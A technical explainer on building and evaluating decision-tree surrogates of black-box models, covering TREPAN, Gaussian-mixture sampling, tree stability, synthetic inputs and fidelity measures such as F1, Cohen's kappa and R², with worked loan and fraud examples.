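# Decision-Tree Surrogates for Explaining Black-Box AI Systems

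## What a surrogate decision tree is

A surrogate decision tree is a small, readable model trained to copy the outputs of a complex one. The complex model might be a neural network that scores loan applications, or a random forest (a model that pools the votes of many decision trees) that predicts who will develop diabetes. The surrogate is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests. If the two models give the same output on nearly every input, someone who cannot follow the complex model can learn a good deal about how it behaves by reading the flow chart. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, introduced TREPAN, the best-known early algorithm for building such trees, in 1995.

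The complex model is usually called a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that the term can mean either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. Deep neural networks tend to be too complicated, while COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict re-arrest, is proprietary. The difference hardly matters for building a surrogate, because the method needs only the ability to run the model on a chosen input and observe the output. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) calls this blackbox access. An input run through the model for this purpose is called a query.

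Querying a model can be enough to build a close surrogate of it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built surrogates of medical risk models using only queries and a calculator, in a median of 16 minutes per run. The surrogates' predictions differed from the models' by an average of 0.126 on the log-odds scale, or about three percentage points for a patient with a 50% risk.

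### From tests to an output

A decision tree has leaves and internal nodes, and each internal node holds a test. In the simplest trees, the test is an axis-aligned split, which compares one feature of the input with one threshold (for example, whether income is at most 40,000). An input starts at the top node (the root), goes left or right depending on the result of each test, and stops at a leaf, whose label is the tree's output.

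Bastani and colleagues write this as a recursion. A leaf is a constant function, $N(x) = y$. An internal node tests whether $x_i \le t$. It returns its left child's output, $N_L(x)$, if the input passes the test, and its right child's output, $N_R(x)$, if the input fails. The tree's output is the root's output.

Each path from root to leaf is an if-then rule, such as "if income is above 40,000 and there are no missed payments, then approve". Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, note that a tree has an advantage over a loose collection of such rules: every input reaches exactly one leaf, so two rules can never give conflicting outputs for the same applicant.

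People normally grow decision trees from examples with true labels, such as records of past borrowers and whether each one repaid. To grow a surrogate, they run every input through the black box and use its outputs in place of the true labels. The tree-growing algorithm itself doesn't have to change. The Society of Actuaries' article *Surrogate Models*, which uses car-insurance pricing as its example, describes training the black box on one dataset, collecting its predictions on another, and then training a readable model with those predictions as the target. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, observe that even the solvers that search for provably optimal trees would work with the black box's outputs as labels.

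Training the tree on the black box's predictions instead of true labels also makes training data easier to get. True labels are scarce. A bank, for example, has to wait years to learn who repaid a loan. The black box can label any input immediately, including made-up ones.

### Growing the tree one split at a time

To choose a test, the algorithm needs a score for how mixed the outputs are at a node. A common choice is Gini impurity. If the black box gives output $k$ on a share $p_k$ of the inputs at a node, the impurity of the node is

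$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2 .$$

Gini impurity is the chance that two inputs drawn at random from the node, with replacement, have different outputs. It is zero when all the outputs are the same. With two possible outputs, it peaks at 0.5 when they are evenly split.

Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 loan applicants. Before any test, the impurity is $1 - 0.6^2 - 0.4^2 = 0.48$. A test on income then sends the 50 applicants with higher incomes right and the other 50 left. The model approved 45 of those on the right and 15 of those on the left.

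| Group | Applicants | Approved by the model | Gini impurity | Tree's output | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the test | 100 | 60 | 0.48 | approve | 60 |
| Right (higher income) | 50 | 45 | 0.18 | approve | 45 |
| Left (lower income) | 50 | 15 | 0.42 | refuse | 35 |

Half the applicants went each way, so the impurity after the test is $0.5 \times 0.18 + 0.5 \times 0.42 = 0.30$, which is 0.18 lower than the original 0.48. Each leaf takes the majority output of its group, so the one-test tree agrees with the model on 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 applicants. A tree with no test, which approves everybody, agrees on 60.

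The standard way to grow a whole tree is to repeat this step. CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and others published in 1984, tries the available features and thresholds, keeps the test that lowers impurity most, and then repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. Bastani and colleagues use a variant that always splits the leaf that offers the largest drop in impurity. It stops when the tree reaches its size limit or when no split lowers impurity further.

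Even when the goal is agreement, scoring splits by impurity can favor useful splits that scoring by agreement alone would miss. Suppose a second test divides the 50 applicants on the right into 30, all of whom the model approved, and 20, of whom it approved 15. Both new leaves still output "approve", so agreement stays at 80. But impurity over the whole tree falls from 0.30 to 0.285, because the five remaining refusals are now in a group of 20, where a later test has a better chance of separating them from the approvals.

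Procedures of this kind are greedy, meaning that they choose the best test available at each step and never revise it. This makes them fast, but they can miss better trees. For example, a model might approve applicants who have a guarantor or a house but not both, and refuse everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, testing for either one alone leaves both groups evenly mixed, so neither test lowers impurity. An algorithm that stops when no test lowers impurity will stop at the root, although a tree with three tests would copy the model perfectly.

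### Fidelity and accuracy

The 80 in 100 above is the tree's fidelity: the share of inputs on which the tree and the black box agree. For a tree $T$, a black box $f$ and a set of inputs $X$,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[T(x) = f(x)],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the same sum with the true label in place of $f(x)$. It measures how often a model is right about the world, and one can compute it for the tree and for the black box alike.

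Fidelity can also vary from leaf to leaf. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) treats the majority share at a leaf as that leaf's fidelity. In the loan example, this is 90% on the right and 70% on the left, so the rule for higher earners deserves more trust than the overall 80% suggests, and the rule for lower earners deserves less.

When the black box outputs a number rather than a category, the surrogate rarely matches it exactly, so people measure how close the two outputs are. They often use R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In *Task 8*, a tutorial for the software company H2O's commercial modelling tool, a surrogate tree for a credit default model reaches an R² of 0.84.

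A surrogate tree can have high fidelity to a model and still be inaccurate, because it copies the model's mistakes. Suppose a lender's model refuses every applicant under 25, and 15 of the 20 such applicants in a sample would have repaid. A surrogate tree that refuses everyone under 25 agrees with the model on all 20, so its fidelity on this group is 100%, but its accuracy is 25%. A tree that approved all 20 would be 75% accurate but useless as a description of the model, since it would disagree with the model on every applicant in the group. Someone auditing the lender would want the first tree because it shows the model's mistake.

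A surrogate's fidelity and accuracy tend to be related but not equal. On a heart-disease dataset, Craven and Shavlik's neural network was right on 84.5% of test cases and the tree they extracted from it on 81.8%, while the tree and the network agreed on 94.1%. High fidelity also doesn't guarantee high accuracy. *RECAST* (2026), which reconstructs models from their outputs, explains that fidelity counts agreement with the target's errors too. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict numbers. In several cases, a surrogate with high fidelity missed the part of the network's behavior that made the network worth using, and predicted the data worse than a plain linear model trained on the data directly.

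### One region or the whole model

A global surrogate tree approximates the model over all the inputs the analyst cares about. A local one approximates it only for a single input and similar ones, such as a refused applicant and others much like her, and may be useless elsewhere.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a local fitting method. LIME generates altered copies of the input, runs them through the black box, weights each copy by how close it is to the original, and fits a simple model to the weighted results. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted linear models, but their formulation also allows trees, with depth as the measure of complexity. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses trees instead.

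The argument for a local surrogate is that a complex model may behave simply in a small region even when no short description fits it everywhere. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global tree can smooth away distinct regimes. If a lender's model applies different rules to the self-employed, and they make up 3% of applicants, a ten-leaf tree may well omit any test for self-employment with little loss of fidelity.

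Ribeiro and colleagues write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. That is true of a surrogate that matches the black box everywhere, but a good average match does not guarantee a good match near a given input. Published fidelity figures are nearly always averages, so they mean little unless the reader knows which inputs were included. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, shows that an average can mislead even within a local neighbourhood. He fitted logistic surrogates, a simple kind of probability model, around 50 points close to a neural network's decision boundary. The mean squared disagreement was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.1094 near the points that the surrogates were meant to explain.

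### After training or alongside it

Most surrogate trees are fitted to a black box that is already trained and stays unchanged, so the tree must approximate whatever the model learned. The alternative is to train the tree and the network together, either by steering the network towards behaviour that a tree can express or by combining the two into a single model. This requires access to the training process, which an outside auditor rarely has, and it changes the system under study.

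The argument for the alternative is that ordinary trees are too limited. In a survey of methods that combine trees and neural networks, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) judge that typical trees could approximate the small networks of the 1990s but lack the expressive power for deep ones. This applies most clearly to images and other raw data, where a test on a single feature, such as one pixel, means nothing to a reader. Fitting a tree after the model is trained remains common for tables of named quantities such as income and age.

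### Explaining a system or replacing it

A decision tree can explain a black box that continues to make the decisions, or it can replace the black box. A tree used for explanation needs fidelity to the black box, while a replacement needs accuracy and need not resemble the old model.

Rudin argues that in high-stakes settings, people should mostly replace a black box with an interpretable model rather than explain it. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. If the explanation agreed in every case, the black box would be unnecessary. Rudin adds that on structured data, interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes. For example, COMPAS predicts re-arrest no better than a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes.

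Her claim that explanations cannot have perfect fidelity is mathematically too strong. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that turns any random forest into the smallest single tree with identical outputs on every possible input. But that tree may still be far too big to read, so her practical point stands. Vidal and Ferry also hold that complex models do predict better in many situations, and there an explanation fitted afterwards is still needed. An auditor also has to describe the system actually in use, whether or not a better one exists.

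Researchers also disagree about what a good match shows. Bastani and colleagues write that a tree that approximates the model well "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) requires a surrogate only to reproduce the observed behaviour, without claiming to describe the reasoning behind it. The weaker interpretation is safer, because fidelity compares outputs and two very different computations can produce the same outputs.

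### Small enough to read, large enough to match

A surrogate tree large enough to copy the black-box model well is too large to read. Each leaf gives the same output for every input that reaches it, so copying the model in finer detail takes more leaves, and the number of nodes grows quickly with depth. A full tree four tests deep has 15 internal nodes and fits on a page, while one ten tests deep has 1,023.

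Some simple rules need a large tree to copy them. If a model approves applicants whenever their income exceeds their debt, the border between approval and refusal is a diagonal line. Axis-aligned splits can only approximate a diagonal with a staircase, and every extra step requires another node. At the extreme, a tree could give each of the 100 loan applicants its own leaf. It would match the model on all 100, but the reader would learn no more from it than from the list of decisions, and it might well disagree with the model on a new applicant.

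Vidal and Ferry put the compromise into a formula that covers most methods in the field. In the notation used here, the aim is to find the tree that minimises

$$L(T, f) + \lambda R(T),$$

where $L$ measures disagreement with the black box, $R$ measures the tree's complexity (its number of leaves, for example), and $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement one is willing to accept for a simpler tree. The mathematics does not supply a value for $\lambda$. Guidotti and colleagues suggest that it depends on the reader: someone deciding in the middle of a disaster needs a very short explanation, while a specialist reviewing a loan has time for a longer one and may prefer it.

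## Choosing inputs and growing the tree

Every test in a decision tree divides the examples that reach it, so a tree-growing algorithm chooses its deepest tests using very few examples. Suppose a tree is grown from 300 patients and each test splits its patients evenly. The algorithm chooses the root test using all 300, but after four tests each branch holds about 19 patients, and after seven only two or three. With 19 patients and a dozen features, some threshold will probably separate the outputs well by chance.

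When too few examples reach a deep node, the builder of a surrogate can remove the shortage by generating inputs that would reach the node and querying the black box on them. If the tree is grown from true labels instead, the only fix is to collect more data. The surrogate's builder has to decide which inputs to generate, and that decision affects which parts of the model's behaviour the tree describes.

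### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN to use queries. It first labels the training examples with the network's outputs. The tree starts as a single leaf. TREPAN then repeatedly picks a leaf, generates inputs that would reach it, chooses a test, and adds two new leaves below it.

TREPAN generates inputs for a leaf using the tests on the path from the root as constraints. Suppose the path requires an income above 40,000 and no missed payments, and 120 of the training applicants satisfy both conditions. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing any test, so here it would generate another 880. It draws each feature's value separately at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the constraints. It uses the observed frequencies for categorical features and a smoothed version of the observed values for numerical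 ones. The network then labels the new inputs.

TREPAN scores candidate tests by gain ratio, which, like the drop in impurity, is higher for tests that better separate the outputs. It then tries to extend the best single-feature test into an m-of-n test, which passes when at least m of n listed conditions hold.

Most tree-growing algorithms finish one branch before starting on the next. TREPAN instead always expands the leaf $n$ with the highest value of

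$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the tree's estimated fidelity on those inputs. The product is the share of all inputs on which the tree disagrees with the network at that leaf. In the loan example, each of the two leaves receives half the applicants, with a fidelity of 90% for higher earners and 70% for lower earners. Their scores are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so TREPAN would split the lower earners next. A leaf that is wrong half the time but receives only 4% of inputs scores 0.02 and has to wait. This order matters when there is a size limit, because it spends the permitted nodes where there is most disagreement to remove.

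TREPAN makes a node a leaf if there is a high probability that nearly all inputs reaching it get the same output. Craven and Shavlik set both tolerances to 0.05, which means 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs agree. By a binomial calculation, 59 matching outputs in a row would be enough, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. TREPAN keeps querying until it can decide whether the node meets this condition. It also stops growing the tree at a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments.

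### Results on four datasets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with one hidden layer of at most 40 units. The tasks were diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising protein-coding DNA, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes. For comparison, they also grew trees from the true labels with C4.5, a standard algorithm of the time.

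| Task | Examples | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than C4.5's trees on every task. The advantage over C4.5 was statistically significant on all tasks except the promoter task. TREPAN's trees also had fewer internal nodes, averaging 10 on the protein-coding task compared with 155 for C4.5, although a single m-of-n test can contain many conditions.

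The gain in accuracy is more likely to come from the network's outputs, which gave TREPAN better training data and more of it, than from the m-of-n tests, which C4.5 doesn't use. Craven and Shavlik also ran ID2-of-3, which grows trees with m-of-n tests from the true labels, and it was less accurate than TREPAN on all four tasks (74.6% on heart disease, for example). The networks beat the conventional trees on all four tasks, so copying them could improve accuracy. The gain would probably be smaller or absent on a task where the network is no better than an ordinary tree.

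Oddly, the promoter tree matched the correct answer more often (87.6%) than it matched the network's answer (85.7%). The network was wrong on 9.4% of cases. Because this task has only two possible outputs, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. These three percentages therefore imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of cases. The tree reproduced only about 40% of the network's errors, so someone reading it to find the network's mistakes would miss most of them.

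### Sampling inside a node's box

The algorithm that Bastani and colleagues published in 2017 also generates new inputs for each split, but it draws them from a model of the data as a whole. It begins by fitting a Gaussian mixture to the training inputs. This treats the data as a blend of $K$ clusters, where cluster $j$ has weight $\phi_j$ and, for each of the $d$ features, its own bell curve with mean $\mu_{ji}$ and spread $\sigma_{ji}$:

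$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \phi_j \prod_{i=1}^{d} \mathcal{N}(x_i;\ \mu_{ji}, \sigma_{ji}).$$

With axis-aligned splits, the path to a node confines each feature to an interval from $s_i$ to $t_i$ (possibly unlimited on one side or both), so the inputs that reach the node form a box. To sample inside the box, the algorithm first works out the share $q_j$ of each cluster that lies in it. Features are independent within a cluster, so $q_j$ is the product, over all features, of the area under the cluster's bell curve between $s_i$ and $t_i$. The new weight of cluster $j$ is its old weight times this share, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1:

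$$w_j = \frac{\phi_j\, q_j}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k\, q_k} .$$

The algorithm then picks a cluster according to the new weights and draws a value for each feature from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at the edges of the box.

For example, suppose 80% of applicants belong to a lower-income cluster and 20% to a higher-income one, and only applicants with incomes above 60,000 reach a given node. If 5% of the lower-income cluster and 60% of the higher-income cluster meet that condition, multiplying each cluster's share of applicants by the fraction that meets it gives 0.04 and 0.12. The algorithm therefore draws a quarter of the node's inputs from the lower-income cluster and three quarters from the higher-income one.

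The older born-again tree method, which Leo Breiman and Nong Shang proposed in 1996, uses rejection sampling. It draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the node. In the example above, it would keep 16% of its draws. After ten even splits, it would keep about one in a thousand, so data near the leaves would again be scarce. Bastani and colleagues gave the born-again method the same Gaussian mixture as their own and compared the two on a forest that predicts diabetes risk and on a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Their trees had higher fidelity than the born-again trees at every size they tried.

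### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Bastani and colleagues also proved that their tree converges as the number of samples grows. The tree it converges to, $T^*$, is the one that the same greedy procedure would build if it could calculate every impurity exactly instead of estimating it from samples. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is some number of samples $n$ for which, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the extracted tree $\hat{T}$ satisfies

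$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\left[\hat{T}(x) = T^*(x)\right] \ge 1 - \epsilon ,$$

where $P$ is the distribution that supplies the inputs. The proof assumes that $P$ has a continuous, bounded density and a finite range, which one can arrange by cutting off the far tails of the Gaussians. It also assumes that each node has a single best test and a single best label, with no ties.

The black box $f$ doesn't appear in this inequality, so the theorem shows that sampling error disappears, but not that $T^*$ is a good copy of $f$. For example, if a small tree has to approximate a diagonal border with a few coarse steps, further queries only place those steps more exactly. The theorem also gives no formula for the number of samples needed, and its probabilities refer to the fitted mixture $P$, which may not resemble the actual applicants.

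The quality of the trees therefore has to be tested by experiment. Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with ones that CART grew using only the original training inputs, labelled by the black box. For classification tasks, they measured fidelity by the F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses and equals 1 for a perfect match. For tasks with numerical outputs, they used the mean squared difference, where lower is better.

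| Dataset | Measure | Copying a forest: sampled inputs | Copying a forest: CART | Copying a network: sampled inputs | Copying a network: CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | F1 | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy | squared difference | 2.29 | 2.51 | 2.37 | 2.59 |
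| Student grades | squared difference | 0.40 | 0.64 | 4.27 | 5.10 |

Sampling helped every time, but often only a little. The largest gain in F1, from 0.818 to 0.900, came on the prostate-cancer data, which has only 97 patients. That makes sense if sampling helps by making up for a lack of examples.

A small gain in fidelity can make a large difference to how well a tree performs the task. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), an earlier version of the work, compared trees that copied the pole-balancing controller and were limited to 31 nodes in total. The tree grown from sampled inputs agreed with the controller on 86.8% of test states, and the CART tree on 83.8%. When used to balance the pole, the sampled tree scored 190.0 and the CART tree 35.6, compared with 200.0 for the controller.

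### Getting the same tree twice

A tree built from random inputs may differ from one run to the next. To measure stability, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest with each method, compared them in pairs, and calculated the share of nodes in the same position that had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 samples, the average share was 0.52 for their method and 0.22 for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the averages were 0.67 and 0.25, so about a third of the nodes still differed between runs even with the better method.

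Whether this matters depends on how the tree is used. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) point out in *Approximation Trees* that a tree that replaces the model explains its own decisions correctly, even if chance played a part in its structure. But if the tree is meant to explain the model, a test that would change on the next run may reflect the sample more than the model.

In *Distillation Decision Tree*, Lu and Lee (2022) proved that if there is a unique best split, the chosen split converges to it as the number of queries $n$ grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Their proofs treat one split at a time and average the black box's output over all the other features.

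Exact ties are rare, but near-ties are common, and they are what makes stability expensive. The method of Zhou and colleagues estimates, at each node, the probability that a fresh set of inputs would lead to a different split. If this is above a chosen limit $\alpha$, the method generates more inputs. The required number is roughly

$$n' = n \left( \frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p} \right)^2,$$

where $p$ is the current estimate of that probability and $Z$ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose 10,000 inputs leave a 30% chance of a different split and the limit is 10%. Then $Z_p$ is 0.52 and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.28, so the node needs about 60,000 inputs. If two tests are half as far apart in impurity, separating them takes about four times as many.

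Zhou and colleagues tried this on a forest trained on simulated data, building 100 five-level trees from the same forest at each of three limits on inputs per split: 10,000, 100,000 and a million. With a limit of a million, all 100 trees had the same structure, while the lower limits produced several structures. Average fidelity to the forest stayed at about 95% at all three limits. This may be why *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021), which used TREPAN to help generate test cases, could report fidelity above 90% while requiring only 30 inputs per split, though that figure doesn't show whether its trees were stable.

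On real data, stability was harder to get. Zhou and colleagues copied a forest that diagnoses severe depression from an 88-question survey of 836 people. They allowed up to 500,000 inputs per split, and some splits reached that limit without a clear best choice. The same tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. It uses at most five questions per patient and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time. All the runs copied the same forest, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a forest trained on a different sample of patients would lead to a different tree.

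### Inputs that cannot exist

TREPAN generates each feature's value separately, which ignores the relationships between features. Suppose 30% of a lender's applicants are under 25 and 40% have worked for more than 20 years. Nobody is in both groups, but if an algorithm draws age and years of work independently, 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of its inputs will describe someone under 25 who has worked for more than 20 years.

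The problem gets worse deeper in the tree. At a node that receives only applicants under 25, the algorithm restricts age but still draws years of work from the distribution for all applicants, so 40% of its made-up inputs are impossible. The black box gives an output for each, although nothing in its training determined what that output should be. The algorithm then looks for a test that separates these outputs, and a reader may mistake the resulting split for the lender's policy on young applicants.

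A Gaussian mixture reduces the problem because it can put younger and older applicants in separate clusters with different work histories. But Bastani and colleagues still treat the features within each cluster as independent, and they leave more expressive input distributions to future work.

Zhou and colleagues start from real records instead. They copy a record, add a little random noise to its numerical features, and occasionally switch a category to a neighbouring one. The changes are small, so an altered copy of a 23-year-old's record will seldom show 20 years of work experience. At deeper nodes, they alter only the records that reach the node and check that the altered copies would reach it too. The drawback is that if only five real records reach a node, every new input there is a variation on those five records.

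### Building a tree without the training data

Sometimes the builder has no access to real records, for example because they are confidential. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, studied this case with a network that predicts which credit-card clients in Taiwan will default. They drew made-up inputs from various standard distributions, labelled them with the network and fitted a tree.

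The tree's fidelity was 82.7% on the made-up inputs but only 25.3% on the real clients. Its first test was whether a past payment exceeded 373,000, and it output "no default" for everyone above that figure. Only 6 of the 30,000 real clients were above it. Another 29,928 ended up in a single leaf that output "default". A builder without the real data would have seen only the 82.7% and could not have known how badly the tree described the network.

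Marton and colleagues' alternative, the I-Net, produces a decision tree from a network's weights alone, without querying the network. They generate many artificial datasets, train a network on each, and then train another network, the I-Net, to convert the weights of any such network into a tree. The I-Net outputs a feature and a threshold for each internal node, and a probability for each leaf. During training, its score depends on how well its trees match the networks on the artificial data that those networks learned from. Because the I-Net needs access to the weights, it isn't a black-box method, and an outside auditor who can only run the model could not use it.

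Across eight real datasets, the I-Net's trees averaged 86.2% fidelity. Trees fitted to made-up inputs averaged 73.2% with the mixed distributions, 72.8% with uniform ones and 59.7% with normal ones. The I-Net was best on six of the eight datasets.

The credit example is weaker evidence for the I-Net than it first appears. The I-Net's tree reached 75.8%, but the 25.3% tree was an unlucky draw. Over ten trials on the same dataset, the same sampling method averaged 69.2%, and uniform sampling averaged 74.8%. The network was also easy to imitate. The 25.3% tree output "default" for all but seven clients and agreed with the network on 25.3% of all clients, so the network must have output "default" for about a quarter. A tree with no tests that always output "no default" would therefore have had a fidelity of about 75%, almost as high as the I-Net's.

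### Choices for the builder

Using only real inputs guarantees that every input is possible and that common cases count for more than rare ones. With tens of thousands of records and a shallow tree, real inputs may be enough. Made-up inputs are worth adding when data is scarce, when the tree is deep, or when an auditor wants to know how the model treats unusual cases that the records barely cover. When some real data is available, a mixture is usually a good default. TREPAN uses every real example that reaches a node and makes up only the shortfall. The credit example is a strong reason to set aside some real inputs for measuring the tree's fidelity, whatever inputs it was grown from.

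A builder can also aim queries at the places where the output changes instead of drawing them at random. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) tested this on black boxes that were decision trees. Two of the methods it compared, PathFinding and TRA, recover a tree that gives the same output as the original on every possible input. TRA usually needs orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding. It uses counterfactual explanations, each of which is an input similar to a given one but with a different output. The input distribution doesn't matter when recovery is exact, but a readable tree generally can't match a neural network everywhere, and then the distribution determines where the mismatches fall.

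Many black boxes give a probability as well as a decision, and the builder can train the tree on either. Suppose a model approves all 20 applicants at a node, ten with a probability of 0.9 and ten with a probability of 0.6. If the tree is trained on decisions, the node is pure and growth stops. If it is trained on probabilities, the node's impurity, calculated from the average probability, is 0.375, and a test that separates the two groups lowers it to 0.33. Zhou and colleagues use probabilities, which carry more information per query and show where the model is close to changing its decision. Decisions are the better target if the reader cares only about who gets approved, because a small tree then doesn't use nodes on differences in confidence that never change an outcome. They are also the only option when the black box returns nothing else.

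The simplest stopping rule is a size limit, which keeps the tree readable but may stop its growth while its predictions still differ from the model's in important places. TREPAN's purity test avoids unnecessary splits, though on a complicated model the size limit will often take effect first. Zhou and colleagues offer a statistical rule for random forests. It stops splitting a node when the forest's predictions there vary no more than would be expected from random variation in the training sample. They tested it on 500 simulated datasets generated from a single step function plus noise. The rule allowed the one correct split in all but three cases and never allowed a second. But on their real datasets, the trees reached the depth limit before the rule applied.

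That rule requires an estimate of how much the model would change with different training data, which is available for random forests but for few other kinds of model. A scientist who wants to learn about depression from the forest has good reason to ignore patterns that arose by chance in the training data, but an auditor of a lender's model does not, because those patterns can still lead the lender to refuse people.

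## Measuring how well the tree matches the model

Once a tree is built, its builder has to measure how closely it matches the black box. The most obvious measure is the agreement rate, but other measures can rank the same trees differently. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and listed 34 that compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's. Those 34 use accuracy, F1, squared error, correlation and several other scores, so a fidelity of 0.9 in one publication may mean something different from 0.9 in another.

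### When one output is rare

Suppose a bank's model flags 50 of the 1,000 transactions in a test set as possible fraud. Tree A has no splits and never flags anything. It agrees with the model on 950 transactions, so its fidelity is 95%, but it misses all 50 flags.

The builder of tree B gave extra weight to flagged transactions while growing it. Tree B flags 85 transactions, including 40 of the 50 that the model flags. It misses the other 10 and flags 45 that the model does not, so it agrees with the model on 945 transactions, five fewer than tree A.

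| Measure | Tree A (never flags) | Tree B (flags 85) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Agreement where the model flags | 0% | 80% |
| Agreement where the model does not flag | 100% | 95.3% |
| F1 for flags | 0 | 0.59 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.57 |

Agreement per class, in the second and third rows, is the easiest of these to interpret. F1 combines the two kinds of mistake into one number. If the tree and the model both flag $a$ inputs, only the tree flags $b$, and only the model flags $c$, then

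$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}.$$

For tree B, F1 is 80/135, or 0.59. The formula leaves out the 905 transactions that neither the tree nor the model flags, so these easy cases can't inflate the score. F1 depends on which output the analyst counts as positive. If that output is "not flagged", both trees have an F1 of 0.97. Macro-F1 avoids this choice by averaging the F1 scores of all the classes.

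Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate that would result if the tree and the model each flagged their usual share of inputs, but at random. Tree A never flags, so it would agree with the model 95% of the time by chance, and its kappa is 0. For tree B, $p_e$ is 0.05 × 0.085 + 0.95 × 0.915 = 0.874, which gives a kappa of 0.57.

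Correcting for chance can reverse a ranking in practice too. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers that judged the written reasoning of language models. The classifiers agreed on 82.3% of cases in one group, with a kappa of 0.35, and on 80.8% in another, with a higher kappa of 0.42.

Agreement per leaf shows how often each rule matches the model, which none of these scores provides. Suppose all 85 of tree B's flags come from one leaf, whose rule is "if the amount is over 5,000 and the account is less than a month old, then flag". The model flags only 40 of those 85 transactions, so the leaf's fidelity is 47%. Although tree B captures 80% of the model's flags, anyone who took this rule to be the model's would be wrong about more than half of the transactions it covers.

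### When the outputs are numbers

For numerical outputs, the usual measures are the mean squared difference and R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \left(T(x) - f(x)\right)^2}{\sum_x \left(f(x) - \bar f\right)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the model's average output. A perfect copy has an R² of 1. A tree that always outputs the average has an R² of 0, and a tree that does worse than that has a negative one.

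R² depends on both the tree's error and how much the model's outputs vary. Suppose a tree's estimates of default risk typically differ from the model's by 5 percentage points. If the model's outputs have a standard deviation of 20 points across all applicants, R² is 1 − 25/400 = 0.94. Among applicants with steady jobs, the standard deviation might be only 6 points, and the same typical error would give an R² of 0.31.

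It helps to report the typical error in familiar units alongside R². In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, the language model's surrogates of neural networks had a high average R² of 0.923, but their predictions differed from the networks' by an average of 0.269 on the log-odds scale. For a patient with a 50% risk, that is a difference of nearly seven percentage points, which a doctor might consider too much.

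If people use a score cutoff to make decisions, the builder should also measure how often the tree and the model lead to the same decision, because a small error in the score can reverse the decision for anyone near the cutoff. For an agent that acts over many steps, the reward it earns matters too.

### How many test inputs are enough

Fidelity measured on a sample is an estimate. If the tree and the model agree on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ randomly chosen inputs, the textbook 95% confidence interval is

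$$\hat p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat p (1 - \hat p)}{n}} .$$

For 97% agreement on 1,000 inputs, the margin is about 1 percentage point. On 100 inputs it is 3.3 points, which puts the top of the interval above 100%. The formula fails when the tree and the model agree on every input, because the margin is then zero no matter how few inputs were tested.

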